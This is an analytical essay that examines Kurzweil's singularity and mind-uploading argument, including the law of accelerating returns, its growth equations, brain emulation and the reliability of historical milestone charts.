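# The technological singularity as an escape velocity argument: accelerating returns and the promise of mind uploading

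## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges who question it by text message cannot tell it from a person. He expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, he predicts, this connection will have multiplied human intelligence millions of times over, an event he calls the Singularity. According to *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review in *Nautilus*, he also expects that by 2030 medicine will add more than a year to lifespan for each year that passes. The review also discusses the possibility of restoring someone who dies in an accident, from a record kept in the cloud, into a newly made body.

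Together these dates amount to a promise that people alive now need not die with their bodies if they can last a couple more decades. By then, according to the argument, mind uploading will make it possible to copy or move a particular person's mind into a computer. Kurzweil (2005) had already given mind uploading a section in *The Singularity Is Near*, at the end of a chapter on working out how the brain operates. He wrote there that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever.

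The promise rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil thinks most people underrate the consequences because they expect change to continue at its recent pace. He illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday. After seven more doublings, they have covered the lake and killed the fish.

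### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, one of the founders of computing, about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence of summary, without quotation marks, and does not mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil later printed a trimmed version in quotation marks as von Neumann's words, both in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and in the 2005 book.

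The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil's 2005 quotation of the passage stops just before this condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century.

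Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the creation of superhuman intelligence. He had used the word in a magazine article in 1983 and in a novel in 1986, but the version that spread was his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from artificial intelligence, large computer networks, very close links between people and machines, or biology. Its arrival would bring a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part, and thought that without it there would be a glut of technical riches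 that nobody could properly absorb.

Kurzweil's singularity is gentler than Vinge's and keeps people at the centre. In 2001 he defined it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history, and in 2005 as a future period in which such change irreversibly transforms human life. By 2024 he defined it as the merger of people with AI, which was already part of the earlier accounts. Vinge (2005) classed this kind of singularity as a "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years, and contrasted it with a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours.

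People may achieve uploading themselves or have machines do it for them, depending partly on whether the takeoff is soft or hard. In a soft takeoff, people have time to change along with their machines. In a hard takeoff, the machines get ahead of people, and what happens to people depends on what the machines then do. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published exchange with Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More described the hard case as one in which humans have no guaranteed place, though in the happier versions benevolent AIs raise humans to their own level by uploading them.

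### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" for several different ideas, often in the same paragraph. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

- *Accelerating change*, which is Kurzweil's school. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore put dates on it.
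- *The intelligence explosion*, which is Good's. Machines able to design better machines set off a runaway rise in machine intelligence.
- *The event horizon*, which is Vinge's. Once minds greater than human ones are at work, people can no longer predict what follows.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while their strong versions tend to contradict one another. A smooth curve would let forecasters predict progress beyond the horizon, where prediction is supposed to be impossible. An intelligence explosion that begins when machines reach some level of ability would also depart from that curve.

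Kurzweil relies on the first idea for his dates and on something close to the second for his means. The third is a problem for him, because if nobody can say anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can say that it contains uploads. He answers this in the exchange with More, arguing that the horizon exists only for minds of the present kind, and that as people enhance themselves they will be able to follow changes that would baffle anyone today. That may well be true of people in 2045, but it doesn't help someone forecasting in 2005 or 2024 with an unenhanced mind.

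"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, which people sometimes attribute to Kurzweil but which he rejects. A mathematical singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x is undefined at zero and grows without limit as positive x approaches zero. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a technological equivalent. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest machines. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an infinite number of doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the series at some point. Kurzweil's argument does not depend on such a series, since on his account growth stays finite at every date and "singularity" is a metaphor for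 a change that people cannot yet comprehend.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expects human minds to have been enlarged by a factor of millions by then, a change he judges big enough to be called a singularity. The shape of an exponential curve does not single out that year, because the curve has no corner or end point.

### Uploads, emulations and connectomes

Kurzweil's preferred route to a machine existence is gradual. People add computing capacity to their brains until the biological share of their thinking is small, and there need not be a single moment of copying. The other route is to copy the brain, and researchers have worked out its steps in far more detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.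 Building one means recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and then running a model that fits both, with a real or simulated body for it to control. Nobody yet knows what level of detail is needed, and whether neurons and their connections are enough or a faithful model would have to include individual molecules.

What counts as an upload depends on the difference between simulation and emulation. In Zanichelli and colleagues' usage, a simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so because the same internal causes produce them. Their example is a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples of it) trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine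 the state of the diarist's brain. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

Programs can already imitate a particular person using only that person's writings, and they will get better as language models do. However convincing they become, these programs are not uploaded minds, because they are built from what the person wrote rather than from a copy of the person's brain.

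A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It is only part of what an emulation needs. The standard mapping method destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. The images show where the connections run but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly each connection acts.

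Zanichelli and colleagues use "whole brain" for any model that includes at least 90 per cent of the original brain's neurons. That threshold is sensible for neuroscience, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a model could meet it with more than eight billion missing. Someone considering uploading their mind might want to know which neurons were left out.

The standard a brain model has to meet depends on its purpose. Chalmers uses brain emulation as one argument that human-level AI is possible, and for that he needs only a rough copy of any brain that reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour. An upload has to preserve a particular person's memories and character. Engineers could therefore emulate a brain, by a reasonable definition, without uploading anyone.

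### What escape velocity means

Writers on these subjects often borrow the phrase "escape velocity" from rocketry, where it has a more exact meaning. Raising one kilogram by one metre near the ground takes about 9.8 joules of energy. The Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong, and each further metre takes less energy than the last. The energy per metre shrinks fast enough that the total needed to go from the surface to infinity is finite. For each kilogram it is GM/R, or about 62.5 million joules, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and R its radius. If gravity were as strong at every height as it is near the ground, the total would be infinite and no launch speed would be enough to escape.

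An object launched from Earth's surface never falls back if its kinetic energy per kilogram, ½v², is at least GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are Earth's mass and radius. Setting the two equal gives the escape velocity, v = √(2GM/R), or about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance. Gravity keeps slowing the object but never stops it.

Escape is possible because gravity weakens quickly enough with distance. If it only halved each time the distance doubled, the total energy needed to keep climbing would still grow without limit, though very slowly, and everything thrown upwards would eventually fall back.

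Technology differs from a thrown stone in two ways. A stone gets one push at the start, whereas research keeps pushing, like a rocket, which can leave the Earth at any speed as long as its fuel lasts. And while gravity weakens as the stone rises, research may get harder as it advances, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. The physics still provides a useful comparison of rates. Judging a claim that some process will reach escape velocity requires knowing what pushes it, what resists it, and whether the resistance grows more slowly than the push. Acceleration alone does not settle this, because the push can grow every year while the resistance grows faster.

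Three separate claims use the escape velocity metaphor. The first is that research sustains itself because better machines do more research, which produces better machines, and these gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The second is that people can reach longevity escape velocity, a threshold associated with the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, at which medicine improves so fast that a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking with age. Unlike a spacecraft that has reached escape velocity and needs no further thrust, a person past this threshold still depends on medicine continuing to improve. If the improvements stop, their remaining life expectancy starts shrinking again.

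The third use of "escape velocity" describes minds leaving the body. The cultural critic Mark Dery chose *Escape Velocity* as the title of his 1996 book on computer culture, in which the wish to be rid of the flesh was a recurring theme. In this use, the term no longer compares one rate of progress with another, and the difficulty is whether the uploaded mind is the same person who left the body. More, himself a supporter of radical life extension, worried in 2002 that talk of this kind attracts people who want salvation, and that some of them were already neglecting diet and exercise because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil replied that the longing for salvation might itself have been an anticipation of the singularity.

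### The argument in six premises

Kurzweil does not set his case out as a list. Reduced to the steps that the promise of uploading requires, it runs as follows.

1. Technology improves at an accelerating rate.
2. The acceleration feeds itself, because the products of each stage are the tools for the next.
3. Artificial intelligence takes over research and speeds it up further.
4. The things uploading requires, such as brain scanning, computing power and an understanding of how brains work, either improve along with these trends or yield to that faster research.
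5. People alive today can last until uploading is available.
6. The upload is the same person as the one whose brain was the original.

All six premises must be true for the promise to hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. They are not independent, however, because some of them support each other. In 2005 Kurzweil conceded that unaided humans could not keep pace with ever faster change, and he relied on machine intelligence to continue the trend. Vinge wrote that if machines never learned to handle the growing complexity of design work, the hardware curves would level off, and the result would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. By this reasoning, if the third premise failed, the first would eventually fail too.

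Still, one premise can be false while the other is true. Technology might accelerate only because societies keep adding scientists and money. In that case, the first premise is true, the second is false, and the acceleration lasts only as long as societies keep adding them.

Developments since 2005 have begun to weaken the link between the third and fourth premises. That year, Kurzweil expected detailed knowledge of every region of the human brain within two decades. He expected this knowledge to make software models of human intelligence possible by the mid-2020s, so AI and brain models would arrive at about the same time. By 2024 he was crediting the advances in AI to new algorithms and very large quantities of data. The resulting language models contain no map of anyone's brain, and complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as worms and flies. AI may still speed up neuroscience,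 but that is now a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The fifth premise depends on dates, and different people will get different answers. In 2002, More's best guess put the great transition around the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties. He said he hoped he was being too pessimistic.

No trend line is evidence for or against the sixth premise. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey. Someone could accept the first five premises, hear a finished emulation correctly answer questions about its childhood, and still deny that the person who was scanned had survived.

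## How the law of accelerating returns is supposed to work

Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to support the first two premises, that technology accelerates and that the acceleration feeds itself. He set the law out in his 2001 essay, first as a list of principles covering all of evolution and then as a few equations about computers. The principles and the equations differ on where the money for research comes from, and this difference affects the whole shape of the curve.

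### The mechanism in words

The argument starts from the second premise, that each stage produces the tools for the next. Kurzweil (2004) gives computer design as an example in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now use computers that work out many details of the next generation's design.

Successful technologies also attract more resources. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, and some of that spending pays for further improvement. Kurzweil treats this as a second feedback loop. The first loop makes technology grow exponentially, and the second makes the growth rate rise exponentially too.

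No single technique can sustain accelerating growth. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as the technique nears its limit. According to Kurzweil, the levelling off creates pressure for a replacement and draws research money towards it, and the replacement is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and they took over computing on an S-curve of their own.

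Kurzweil counts five computing paradigms since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The fifth gave rise to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He argues that every paradigm levels off, but computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially because a new paradigm then takes over.

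Kurzweil considers the objection that exponential growth stops when a resource runs out, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they lack food and space. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the growing order of the process itself, meaning the tools each stage provides for the next. The other is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology, these come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology, from human ingenuity and changing markets.

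This may be a fair answer to someone who thinks that ideas will run out, but it leaves out money, which drives the second feedback loop. Spending on computers can grow faster than the economy only until it takes up the whole economy. Matter and energy are also finite, which Kurzweil accepts, though he expects those limits to constrain growth only after this century.

### The equations

The model has two main quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = bV, where dW/dt means the speed at which W is growing. Putting the first equation into the second gives

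dW/dt = abW, and so W = W₀e^(abt).

Here W₀ is the starting level. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil wanted more than that, because in his data on 49 calculating machines the doubling time shrank from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows at a steady rate r of its own, as e^(rt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

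dW/dt = k·e^(rt)·W, where k collects the constants.

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate at time t is k·e^(rt), which grows exponentially. Adding up those growth rates over time makes W proportional to exp((k/r)e^(rt)), a double exponential.

The 2001 essay prints a different solution, in which V equals a constant times (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where Cb, Cc and Cd are also constants. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the expression after the first constant simplifies to Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of t squared. The growth rate in that formula rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. If the growth rate went from 10 to 20 per cent over fifty years, then after another century it would be 40 per cent under the printed formula and 80 per cent under the correct double exponential.

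Sandberg (2009) repeated the t-squared formula in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and also called it a double exponential. Kurzweil had already corrected the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. The error does not undermine Kurzweil's conclusion, since his assumptions do imply a double exponential.

The essay also fits a true double exponential to the historical machines. Calculations per second for $1,000 equal 10^(6 × 3.4^(x/100) − 11), where x is the number of years since 1900. The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. Kurzweil extended the curve through the twenty-first century, and by 2100 it reaches about 2 × 10^58. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to roughly 5 × 10^50 operations per second, so $1,000 would have to buy more than 40,000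 tonnes of computer running at that limit. This is hard to reconcile with his view that physical limits will not matter until a later century.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known numbers come from a simpler assumption, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concluded from this that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that its first 25 years would see 100 years of progress at that rate.

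The sum is easy to redo. If the rate in 2000 counts as 1, then after t years it is 2^(t/10), and total progress over T years is the area under that curve:

(10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1).

This gives about 67 years of progress in 25 years, about 100 in 30 years, and about 14,800 in a century.

Kurzweil gets his larger figures by counting each decade at the rate of progress reached at its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. For the 25-year figure, the first two decades contribute 20 and 40, and the last five years, at eight times the original rate, contribute another 40. The same method gives the 20 years of progress that he assigned in 2004 and 2005 to the whole twentieth century, whereas integration gives about 14. The method inflates both centuries by the same 39 per cent, so it doesn't affect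 his claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth, a ratio that comes from ten doublings.

Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of the 2005 book, reprinted the figure of 200 centuries unchanged. A defender could say the figure is too low, because Kurzweil also holds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would push the doubling time below ten years. In any case, 14,800 years of progress would transform the world as thoroughly as 20,000. A bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year of progress. The totals simply follow from the assumption of a ten-year doubling, which Kurzweil bases on a chart of historical milestones.

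In 2005 Kurzweil put the point another way. The world would make another twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, takes the sequence literally and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd". If each interval were half the one before, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals do not halve. Successive twenty-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These intervals keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit. The absurdity comes from extending Kurzweil's two rounded numbers as a halving series, which his law does not require.

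### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Growth is hyperbolic when each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of programs that design ever faster computers. The table compares hyperbolic growth with exponential and double exponential growth. All three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at the same speed. The exponential follows dW/dt = W, the double exponential dW/dt = W(1 + ln W), and the hyperbola dW/dt = W².

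| Time | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 3 | 20.1 | about 194 million | no value |

The double exponential becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, while the hyperbola goes to infinity at a particular date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, explains the word "singularity" by a function that has "shot off toward infinity". That description fits the hyperbola in the last column, but Kurzweil's own curves belong in the two columns before it.

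The boundary between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is narrow. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) considered W growing at a rate proportional to a power of itself. A power of exactly 1 gives an exponential, and any higher power gives infinity at a finite date, though with a power of 1.01 that date is a hundred time units away instead of one. A rate of W multiplied by 1 + log W gives a double exponential, which has no such date, but if the logarithmic factor is squared, W again reaches infinity at a finite date.

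Kurzweil works through the higher powers in his 2005 appendix and rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value is proportional to n², where n is the number of users. Kurzweil thinks each user's benefit grows only as the logarithm of n, which makes the total n log n. A term of that form in the growth equation produces a double exponential, whereas Metcalfe's n² would produce a singularity. Kurzweil does not explain why knowledge of computer design should grow as a network's value does, so this argument adds little support.

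In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a better reason to expect growth to stay finite. The usual equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but in practice a person or program has to design a new machine, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and finite gains from those rounds add up to a finite total. Growth could reach infinity only if the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, which Ord doubts is possible.

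Hyperbolas have fitted real data for limited periods. Several researchers fitted one to world population, but according to Sandberg the numbers have departed from it since 1970. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributed the departure mostly to falling fertility and noted that it came long before 2026, a date associated with the predicted infinite population. It is now 2026, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

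A plain exponential has no escape velocity, meaning no threshold it must pass to keep growing rather than fall back. In dW/dt = kW, any positive starting level grows by the same percentage per year, whether it is large or small. The "knee of the curve" that Kurzweil describes, where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, depends on how the graph is scaled. Stretching the vertical axis moves the knee to an earlier date.

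By contrast, Sandberg describes a 2007 model of city growth by Bettencourt and colleagues that does have a threshold. A city of size X produces resources in proportion to X^β, with β greater than 1, and uses resources for upkeep in proportion to X. Below a certain size, upkeep exceeds production and the city shrinks. Above it, growth is faster than exponential and would reach infinity at a finite date if resources allowed. Kurzweil's equations include neither upkeep nor returns of this kind, so they have no threshold comparable to an escape velocity.

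### Whether computing power yields knowledge in proportion

The equations assume that knowledge grows in strict proportion to computing power. If it grew with the square root of computing power instead, W would increase only as the square of time, and any other power below 1 would also make growth slower than exponential. Sandberg cites a pessimistic rule, Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. Exponentially growing investment would then produce first-rate findings at a constant rate, though the number of less important findings might grow as fast as the investment.

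Kurzweil calls his other assumption, that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, conservative. He argues that independent innovations multiply each other's effects, so computing power should grow faster than proportionally. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) applied this idea by setting computing power, V, equal to e^W, where W is knowledge. A constant number of people working at a steady pace without help from computers then produce an ordinary Moore's law. An exponential record is therefore weak evidence that computers are speeding up their own improvement, because the same curve can appear without feedback. If computers do all the work under Moravec's assumption, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date.

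Chess has served as a test of how much performance improves with computing power. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) described chess as a case of sharply diminishing returns, because the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. Ord replies to arguments of this kind that the Elo rating is a logarithmic scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim of exponential progress depends heavily on the choice of scale. For uploading, that choice matters less than whether particular tasks, such as mapping a brain, get done.

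In Kurzweil's model, the rate r is the growth rate of spending on computation. His fitted formula sets it at about 1.2 per cent a year, or a factor of 3.4 in a century. His 2005 appendix puts spending at the time at about $1 trillion a year. At that growth rate, spending would have been nearly $300 billion in 1900, when computing meant mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Actual spending must have grown far faster, and according to the model, computing should then have accelerated much more than it did. Either extra spending produced less than proportional progress, or something else in the model is wrong.

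The principles and the equations also treat spending differently. In the principles, technological success attracts more spending, whereas the equations make spending grow on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology. Sandberg remarks that the reason for this is unclear, and that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a singularity at a finite date. So if Kurzweil's second loop worked as he describes it in words, with nothing to limit it, his equations would give the infinite growth that he rejects. If spending instead levelled off at a ceiling, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

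### Whether a successor always arrives in time

A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential if each paradigm's limit is a fixed multiple of the last one's and the replacements come at regular intervals. If the multiples shrink, growth slows. If the multiples stay fixed but the intervals shrink by a constant factor, the chain reaches infinity at a finite date. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* found a similar problem in the history of economic growth, where eras whose growth rates jump by a constant factor lead to a mathematical singularity. The post avoided this by letting the jumps get smaller, from a factor of 250 for agriculture to 60 for the Industrial Revolution and 15 for the next jump.

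Kurzweil argues that a new technology will arrive in time because a maturing one creates demand for a replacement. This is plausible, and the transistor was invented more than a decade before vacuum tubes reached their limit. But demand can attract research funding without guaranteeing that a replacement exists, and four successful transitions in one industry are a small sample.

Sandberg reports wider support from Meyer and Vallée, who in 1975 described growth in many technologies as a series of S-curves that together rose faster than exponentially. Speed was one of their examples, but airliners have cruised at roughly 900 kilometres per hour since the 1960s. Concorde was faster, but it was too expensive to replace ordinary jets and left service in 2003. Kurzweil could answer that aircraft are not an information technology, which is where he thinks the law shows most precisely. That answer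 narrows the law and leaves open whether brain scanners will improve more like chips or aeroplanes.

Kurzweil holds that the time needed for a paradigm shift halves every decade, so a shift that took ten years in 2000 would take less than four days in 2100. Machine intelligence would help with design, but people or machines would still have to build the factories and run the experiments, and those steps may not speed up at the same rate.

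### One law for biology and technology

Kurzweil applies the law to life as well as machines. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Technology then continued the process even faster. He says that "order" grows throughout, and defines it as information that fits a purpose, which for living things is survival.

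Kurzweil says that order grows exponentially but gives no unit for measuring it. He adds that more complexity does not always mean more order, since a simpler solution can fit its purpose better. If survival is the test, bacteria have done very well for more than three billion years, and it is hard to say how much more order a mammal has.

Some parts of the analogy hold up. DNA gave evolution a way to keep a record of what worked, and once animals had body plans, natural selection could vary them instead of starting afresh. But computing power, knowledge of computer design and spending have no counterparts in biology, so the equations do not apply to it. Neither does the explanation of how one paradigm replaces another, because it depends on investors who see a limit coming and pay for an alternative, and no organism prepares a successor to DNA in this way. Kurzweil calls economic pressure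 the primary force driving technology, and if he is right, the speed of biological evolution is poor evidence for the speed of research.

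## Whether the long record of history shows acceleration

Kurzweil presents accelerating returns as a law of all evolution, so he needs evidence from a much longer period than the history of computing. He offers it in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", near the start of his 2005 book.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil plots key events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration, with biology leading directly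 into technology.

Kurzweil adds a second chart to answer the suspicion that he picked events to suit his case. It combines fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line is thicker because the lists differ over events and dates, but it keeps its slope. A third chart uses 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis made by merging similar events from different lists.

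Modis, who had collected the lists, objected to how Kurzweil used them. According to *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), all the data came from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen sets of milestones. One set was Modis's own guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis supplied them. He admits that the other twelve sets heavily influenced both of these sets. One of the twelve was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

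That still leaves about a dozen lists that roughly agree. The agreement could come from history itself or from the way people write lists of important events.

### Why the points fall on a line

A hypothetical country has had one important event every hundred years for 12,800 years, or 128 events in all. Nothing accelerates, so a plot of the time from each event to the next, with every event included, is a horizontal line at a hundred years.

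Now suppose that a historian knows the recent past well and the distant past badly, and records only one event for each doubling of age. Her list has events from 12,800, 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 6,400 years, then 3,200, and so on down to 100. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so

log(gap) = log(age) − log 2,

which is a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Any other fixed proportion would also give a straight line. The line runs down towards the historian's own date, because she measures every age from there. A historian with the same habits who lived 5,000 years earlier would have drawn a line ending in her own lifetime.

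The real lists look much like this one. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints the dates of 27 of Modis's milestones. The gap after each event ranges from about a third to nine-tenths of the event's age, with a median of almost exactly half. No gap can be longer than the event's age, since the next event must already have happened. Short gaps appear only if the compiler counts events that came close together as separate milestones. Kurzweil gives the telephone, electricity and radio a single point, and Modis puts modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane into one cluster, which he dates to 100 years before 2000. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reuses the series and places that cluster 100 years before 2020.

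The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalised the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly argued, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument does not need him.)

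Modis's dates support Kelly's argument. In 1800, the gaps that followed agriculture, writing, Greek democracy, the invention of zero and the printing press were between 45 and 93 per cent of each event's age. In 2000, the same five gaps were between 41 and 63 per cent. Someone plotting these events in 1800 would have seen a line heading for 1800, slightly rougher than the line heading for 2000 that we see from 2000.

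Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a trend line can be extended into the future only when the time axis is linear, and that the milestone charts show only that acceleration has occurred. This restriction removes the implication that inventions would come a week apart, but it also means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot predict when a singularity will occur. Kurzweil pointed instead to a chart of how fast people adopted communication technologies, which covers a few products of one kind.

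Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, explains how an honest person could produce such a list. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most manage several centuries easily and then struggle, because they remember fewer people from the distant past. Becker thinks Kurzweil has mistaken this fading of memory for a trend in the world. He adds that most of the biological milestones are steps towards human beings, as if they were the goal of evolution, and that the list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the railway, the telegraph, germ theory and the periodic table.

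Four of those omissions are important. The first public steam railway opened in 1825, the electric telegraph entered commercial use in the late 1830s, Louis Pasteur's work on germs followed around 1860, and Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869. The gaps are roughly 12, 25 and 10 years, about as short as the 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. With these events included, milestones in the nineteenth century appear about as closely spaced as those in the late twentieth, and the acceleration between the two periods largely disappears.

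### What a defender can say

Korotayev, who studies long-run trends at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, has a better reply than Kurzweil's fifteen lists. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of great transitions in Moscow, without knowing of Modis's work. The two men did not share a single source. Korotayev fitted both lists with the formula

rate of milestones = C/(t* − t),

where t is the date and t* the date at which the rate becomes infinite. Modis's list gave C = 2.05 and t* = 2029, and Panov's gave C = 1.89 and t* = 2027. In both cases the formula accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation.

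This is a striking match, but it would also appear if people simply remembered less of the distant past. A value of C near 2 means that each gap is about half the time remaining until t*, which is the historian's rule from the example above. The ages also range from billions of years to decades, so a gap can be wrong by half and hardly affect the fit. Both men made their lists around the year 2000, so we would expect them to get dates soon after 2000. Panov's own calculation, by a different method, put the singularity in 2004.

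The two lists also differ in which events they include. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev himself calls the correspondence between them really weak. If history had a fixed set of great turning points, two careful people should have found more of the same ones.

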